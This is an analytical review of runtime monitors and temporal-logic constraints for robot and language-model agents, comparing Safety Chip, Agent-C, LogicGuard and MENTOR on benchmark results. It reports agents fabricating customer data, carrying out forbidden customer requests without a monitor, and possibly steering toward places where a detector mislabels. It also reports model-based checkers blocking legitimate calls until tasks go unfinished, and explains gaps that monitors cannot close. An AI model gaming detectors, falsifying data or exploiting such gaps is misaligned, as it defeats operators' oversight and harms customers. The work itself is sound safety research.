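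A simple remedy is to count a fall only when the alarm sounds several times in a row. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts the share of safe 50-step runs that the program rejects from 92% to about 11%, and requiring three cuts it to about 0.6%. However, the program then ignores very short falls. The calculation also assumes that errors at neighbouring steps are unrelated, which is often false for images. DeepSynth's labels, for example, draw on the last four screen images, so one misread image can produce the same false label four times in a row, and requiring two or three in a row would not filter it out.

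Another option is to keep a probability for each state of the automaton instead of moving it at the first alarm. Suppose Joe really falls at 0.1% of steps and the detector catches 95% of those falls. When it sounds, the probability of a real fall is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

A single alarm therefore has a 98% chance of being wrong, and the agent should treat it as a reason to look again. Here too, repeated looks at the same misleading image aren't new evidence, so a program that multiplies the probabilities as if each look were new evidence will become far too confident.

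Learned detectors make such errors in practice. RoboStep's robots did worse overall when a vision-language model decided whether a step was finished than when programmed rules did. The detector in *When the World Is the Test Suite* stopped accepting failures only when it also missed many successes. Tuli and colleagues' cooking agent followed formulas so well partly because it had reliable labels.

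Research on translating instructions into formulas usually doesn't check whether the sensor readings are correct. The mine rover has the rule □(person → hold), which requires it to stand still whenever a person is nearby. If its sensor doesn't detect the person, the rule won't stop the rover, even if the translation is perfect. Schön and colleagues test whether a command produces the right formula, but they take the sensor's reading as given.

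### Do learned rewards avoid this problem?

A supporter of constraints can reply that learned rewards depend on perception just as much. A network that scores "do not fall" from video also has to recognise a fall, and when its score is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the error came from detecting the fall, handling the "not" or handling the order. With a formula, an engineer can test the fall detector on a thousand labelled images, measure its false alarm rate, and calculate the effect on a 50-step run as above. If the detector is bad, they can replace it without changing the formula or the other detectors.

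I think this reply is largely right, but wrong labels affect the two methods differently. A score that adds up small penalties can tolerate some noise. If Joe loses a point for every alarm, he loses an average of 2.5 points to false alarms in any safe run of 50 steps, so they don't change how safe runs of equal length compare. Under a strict "never" rule, a single wrong label makes the whole run fail. Designers who want the clarity of a formula therefore need much better detectors or a way to carry the uncertainty through the automaton.

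Testing detectors separately also has limits. The test images usually come from ordinary play, while an agent rewarded for satisfying the formula may seek out the places where a detector gives the wrong label. The false alarm rate measured beforehand can then be far too low, so someone has to keep measuring it on the trained agent's runs. For things like folded cloth, it may be impossible to write a good rule, and the detector will have to be a learned model. The part of the formula that concerns the cloth, but only that part, is then as hard to inspect as a learned reward.

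## Whether constrained language-model agents still finish their work

Events are often easier to detect when an agent works through software. A language-model agent in customer service acts through tool calls, each naming a function and its arguments, such as "get order details" with an order number. Its trajectory is a list of these calls and their results, so a program can usually read the labels from the list instead of interpreting images.

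Companies often rent the language models behind their agents and generally can't retrain them on a reward compiled from a formula. They can instead put a runtime monitor between the model and its tools. This program checks the agent's actions against a specification while the agent runs and can block them. But an agent whose calls keep getting blocked may never solve the customer's problem.

### One rule and two trajectories

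τ-bench is a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an online shop or an airline. Under the shop's policy, the agent must confirm who the customer is before it does anything else. A simple version of this rule is "authenticate before showing the account":

(¬show U auth) ∨ □¬show

Here, show is true when the agent calls a tool that reveals account data, and auth is true when a lookup has found a matching customer. This is the pattern for "no belt before the ladder", so it also accepts runs where the agent never opens the account. It is often shortened to ¬show W auth, where W means "weak until".

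In a test case that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera. The table shows a good and a bad trajectory for such a request, and what progression leaves of the rule after each call:

| Call | Good trajectory | Rule | Bad trajectory | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the returns policy | unchanged | Read the returns policy | unchanged |
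| 2 | Look up Sofia by email: found (auth) | *true* | Get the order details (show) | *false* |
| 3 | Get the order details (show) | *true* | | |
| 4 | Return the camera | *true* | | |

A monitor blocks the second call of the bad trajectory after computing that the call would reduce the formula to *false*. The agent can then look up Sofia's email and try again.

The formula's propositions don't record whose account is involved, so it accepts a run in which the agent authenticates Sofia and then opens another customer's order. To prevent this, a monitor has to compare the data in the two calls.

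### The Safety Chip

An early monitor for language-model agents, presented in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), was designed for robots. A language model translated English constraints into LTL, and experts checked the formulas. A program then combined the formulas into one automaton and used it to test every action the robot's planner, GPT-4, proposed. When the monitor blocked an action, a language model explained which constraint it would violate, and the planner tried again.

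In a simulated home, the robot did 20 household tasks with up to five constraints each. These are the results for tasks that involved handling objects:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the constraints | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in its prompt, in English | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% |

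Mistranslated formulas lowered the completion rate because they blocked actions that the robot needed. With checked formulas, the monitor barely lowered it. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten constraints per task, the planner completed 98% of its tasks whether it had the constraints in its prompt or worked under the monitor. But without the monitor, only 34% of its runs were free of violations, and every run with more than five constraints had a violation.

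The tasks were easy to complete in these tests, however. Each prompt contained a worked example with the correct actions for the same task, and Yang and colleagues made sure every household task could be completed under its constraints. The results show that a monitor needn't obstruct an agent that has already been shown how to do the task.

### Why blocking can't bring about "eventually"

In one robot run, the task was to deliver a book to a bookshelf. The monitor blocked the first action because the robot had to visit the bookshelf before the bedside table. Later, the robot put the book on the shelf and declared the task finished. The monitor blocked this too, because a robot that put the book there also had to visit the television and put the mail on the office table. The robot did both and tried to stop again, but it still had to visit a statue because it had been through the hallway.

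An agent breaks a "never" or "not before" rule at a particular step, so the rule holds if the monitor detects that step in advance and blocks it. At worst, the monitor blocks every action, and the rules still hold because an agent that does nothing satisfies both □¬show and ¬show W auth.

Doing nothing, though, violates ◇refund, which requires the agent to issue a refund eventually. As long as the agent can still do so later, no single call breaks the rule, so the monitor has no particular call to block. The monitor can only block calls the agent proposes, so it can't cause a refund that the agent never proposes.

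Refusing to let the agent stop is a partial solution. It worked for the robot because GPT-4 responded by planning a trip to the television. A less capable agent might keep trying to stop until it ran out of turns, and the "eventually" formula would then be false at the end of the run. The monitor can also look ahead and block calls that would make the duty impossible to fulfill, such as closing an order before refunding it, but this doesn't ensure that the agent issues the refund.

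Sometimes the agent should leave the task undone because the constraints contradict it. In three such tests by Yang and colleagues, the Safety Chip stopped the robot without a violation, while the agents without a monitor tried to complete the task and broke the constraints. For the shop, a better duty than ◇refund would therefore be □(approved → ◇refund), where approved means that the policy allows the refund.

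### Agent-C: checking calls while the model writes them

Kamath and colleagues' monitor, Agent-C, can compare data across calls. Its rule language has five basic forms: *before*, *after*, *sequence*, *for all* and *exists*. A program translates the rules into first-order logic, which can refer to individual calls, customers and orders. The full rule for Sofia's case is roughly

∀t (the agent opens order x at t → ∃t′ < t (a lookup at t′ found the owner of x))

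When the agent is about to make a call, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The language model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C fetches any facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. An SMT solver looks for a way to continue the run, with this call included, that satisfies every rule.
4. If one exists, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C deletes the call and has the model write another.

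Step 2 is necessary because a monitor can only prevent a violation that it detects before the call runs. Step 4 requires access to the model's token probabilities, so for closed models such as GPT-5, Agent-C instead discards the whole output and prompts the model again.

Step 3 does little to enforce *after* rules. For example, a rule may require an agent to close every file it opens. While a file is open, the agent can usually still close it later, so the solver keeps allowing other calls. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the run in an error state, which its guarantee doesn't cover.

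Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They compared it with AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the policy in English. These are the results for the shop:

| Agent's model | Monitor | Followed the policy | Followed it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
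| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |

The airline results were less favourable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 42.0% to 43.5% on the combined measure. Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%), although it broke the policy in a fifth of the AgentSpec runs. Agent-C also lengthened Qwen3-32B's runs by 44% on average, to about eight minutes each.

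In another 17 shop tests, the simulated customers asked for things the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tests without a monitor and in none with Agent-C.

The method guarantees the 100% figure only for the rules that someone has written down. The figure doesn't show that the rules capture the policy, or that the agent reports events truthfully. For example, the policy requires the customer's approval before some actions. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records this approval, so the monitor can check that the record exists but not whether the customer agreed.

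An agent that solves Sofia's problem but opens her order too early scores zero in the last column. Agent-C could therefore have raised the scores in that column by making such runs compliant, by helping the agent complete more tasks, or both. None of the measures counts tasks that the agent completed while breaking a rule, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### LogicGuard: rules from a second model

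Agent-C's rules come from a company's policy. In Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo's *LogicGuard* (2025), a second language model proposes them. This "critic" reads completed trajectories, looks for mistakes and wasted effort, and writes LTL rules that forbid or require an action in a given situation. One rule for the game *Minecraft* is

□(has_wooden_pickaxe → ○¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)

which stops the agent from making a second wooden pickaxe. A monitor then enforces the rules on later runs.

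On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. The critic worked only on tasks the agent had failed, for up to two rounds, so some of this gain may come from the extra attempts. In *Minecraft*, the same kind of agent needed 35.8 actions on average to mine a diamond, down from 45.5, and succeeded in five out of five runs, up from four. Its share of failed actions dropped from 23% to 4.5%.

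Blocking helped these agents finish because it interrupted loops, such as picking up and putting down an object that was already in place. But these rules are closer to hints than to an expert's requirements, because LogicGuard drops a rule if the agent triggers it too often, and falls back on a minimal hand-written set if the critic's rules leave no action available. Gokhale and colleagues also allow for fixed safety rules, and a company would have to treat "authenticate first" as one of these.

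### MENTOR: advice as well as blocking

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, address the "eventually" problem directly. Their example is a company's manual for booking business trips. Two of its requirements are that the agent check the distance before booking anything and that it not book flights under 500 km. For a given route, these become

¬(train ∨ flight) W distance_checked

□(short → □¬flight)

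An agent could satisfy both constraints by checking the distance and then stopping. MENTOR therefore also requires the agent to complete the task, using the constraint ◇(train_confirmed ∨ flight_confirmed), which remains unmet until a train or flight booking succeeds.

Before the agent starts, a program turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses calls and its environment chooses the results. At each point in the game, the program marks calls that are unsafe, because they break a rule now or make a later violation unavoidable, and calls that make progress towards an unfulfilled duty. An SMT solver checks the calls' arguments separately.

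Suppose the agent has to get someone from Toronto to Chicago and first tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call and returns the rule with an instruction to check the distance first. The distance is 700 km, so a flight is allowed. The agent then tries to book business class, which the manual allows only for an urgent reason. There is none, so MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests economy class. If the agent makes a harmless call that gets it no closer to a booking, MENTOR lets the call through and adds a reminder. If the agent tries to stop without a booking, MENTOR prevents it from stopping, up to a preset number of calls.

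Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs were correct. This is a strict measure. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each run, passes only 33% of the time. These are the results in four domains of a benchmark called MANTRA:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 | with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
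| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Shop | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

A comparison with AgentSpec suggests that MENTOR's advice matters. Anand and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules using MENTOR's translation process, but AgentSpec only blocks calls, without giving advice. On the shop tasks, the open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 16% without a monitor, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR. With the other monitors, agents often kept repeating blocked calls.

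Llama 3.1 sometimes didn't act on the advice it was given. For models like this, a second version of MENTOR gives zero probability to next tokens that lead only to unsafe calls and raises the probability of tokens that lead to progress. The increase grows the longer the agent puts off the useful call. This raised Llama 3.1's scores from roughly 5–20% to 30–60% across the four domains. Anand and colleagues still can't guarantee that a duty gets done, since the flight may be sold out or the agent may use up its calls. MENTOR also checks only tool calls, so it isn't suitable for tasks that require a conversation with a customer.

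### The 94 percent and the 5 percent

The most pessimistic evidence comes from a systematic review. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, analysed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. They argue that the main measure should be the safe success rate:

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly without a violation) / (all tasks)

Agent-C's combined measure has the same form. The review's main finding about enforcement comes from one study, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as "Very Low", which means that further studies would probably give substantially different figures. They give the same rating to the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance.

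The finding comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. Some agents called the tools directly. Others had a planner and a checker, with the same language model in every role. The checker was a prompted model, not a formal monitor, and was tested with and without the explicit policy rules. After three rejections in a row, the agent's last proposal went ahead anyway, but this was rare.

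A separate program then audited the runs for three kinds of violation: acting before identifying the customer, making an irreversible change without approval, and using unsupported data. The third was the most common, because agents often made up customer details instead of obtaining them.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed, policy checker | Safe and completed, no checker | Safe and completed, policy checker |
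|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

One of Dantas and colleagues' main claims is that "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), but the table doesn't support this. The rate was only 0% to 2.6% without a checker, and adding one left it unchanged or raised it slightly. Total completion hardly changed either. Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" for the extra conversation and computing. Agents with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

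Agents seldom recovered from a rejection. Their success rate after one was about 21% at best in the policy-checked GPT-OSS-20B runs and much lower in some other settings. But these agents seldom succeeded even without a rejection, and rejections were associated with only a small drop in completion. Across all the runs with a checker, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when there were no rejections or tool errors, and 18.7% when there were rejections but no tool errors.

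The figure of 94% needs care too. It is the share of non-compliant proposals that the checker caught for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, although the paper's introduction and conclusion describe it as a share of runs. It can't include all the violations in the audit:

- GPT-OSS-20B did 1,035 shop runs, 345 with each of the three designs, and the audit found unsupported data in 93.7% of them.
- Even if every run in the other two designs had such a violation, so did about 280 of the 345 runs with the policy checker.
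- To catch 94.1% of violations, the checker would have needed more than 4,400 rejections in those runs. In the entire study, the checkers issued about 2,500.

The 94% and the 5% must therefore rest on different definitions of a violation. The checker could catch most of what it classified as unsafe and still miss most of the violations counted in the audit. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a checker that only reads text cannot reliably identify where data came from, and they propose a program that tracks the data's origin.

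### Why the studies disagree

| | Sah and colleagues | Kamath and colleagues | Anand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Shop and airline | Shop and airline | Procedures in eight domains |
| Simulated customer | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None |
| Agents | Two open-weight models | Three open-weight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | Four open-weight models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
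| Checker | The agent's own model | Solver with written rules | Game and solver, with advice |
| Success | Completed, with no violation in the audit | Completed, with no violation of the policy | Correct in all five runs |

Model size doesn't explain the gap. Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models that Sah and colleagues tested, but with Agent-C it safely completed 42.1% of the shop tasks and 39.3% of the airline tasks. Even without a monitor it completed 11.3% and 12.0% safely, well above the 0% to 2.6% for their models. Part of the difference must therefore come from something other than the monitor, such as the prompts, the simulated customers or the audit. The audit may be especially strict, because it counts identifiers that the agent hasn't retrieved from the shop's systems as unsupported data. Read literally, that could include an order number that the customer typed in.

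Kamath and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing the monitor while keeping the tasks, the customers and the agent's model the same. With Qwen3-32B in the shop, DynaGuard doubled the share of runs that followed the policy but cut the safe success rate from 25.5% to 9.6%. It also lowered the safe success rate for the two smaller Qwen3 models, while Agent-C raised it for all three. A monitor can therefore stop agents from finishing their work, but on these tasks a language model's judgements caused the harm, not the written rules.

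Mistaken rejections could explain this pattern. Sah and colleagues found that their checkers sometimes confused the lookups that authenticate a customer with the calls that change an account. If a monitor blocks both the lookup and the call that shows the account, the run satisfies ¬show W auth, but Sofia can't return her camera.
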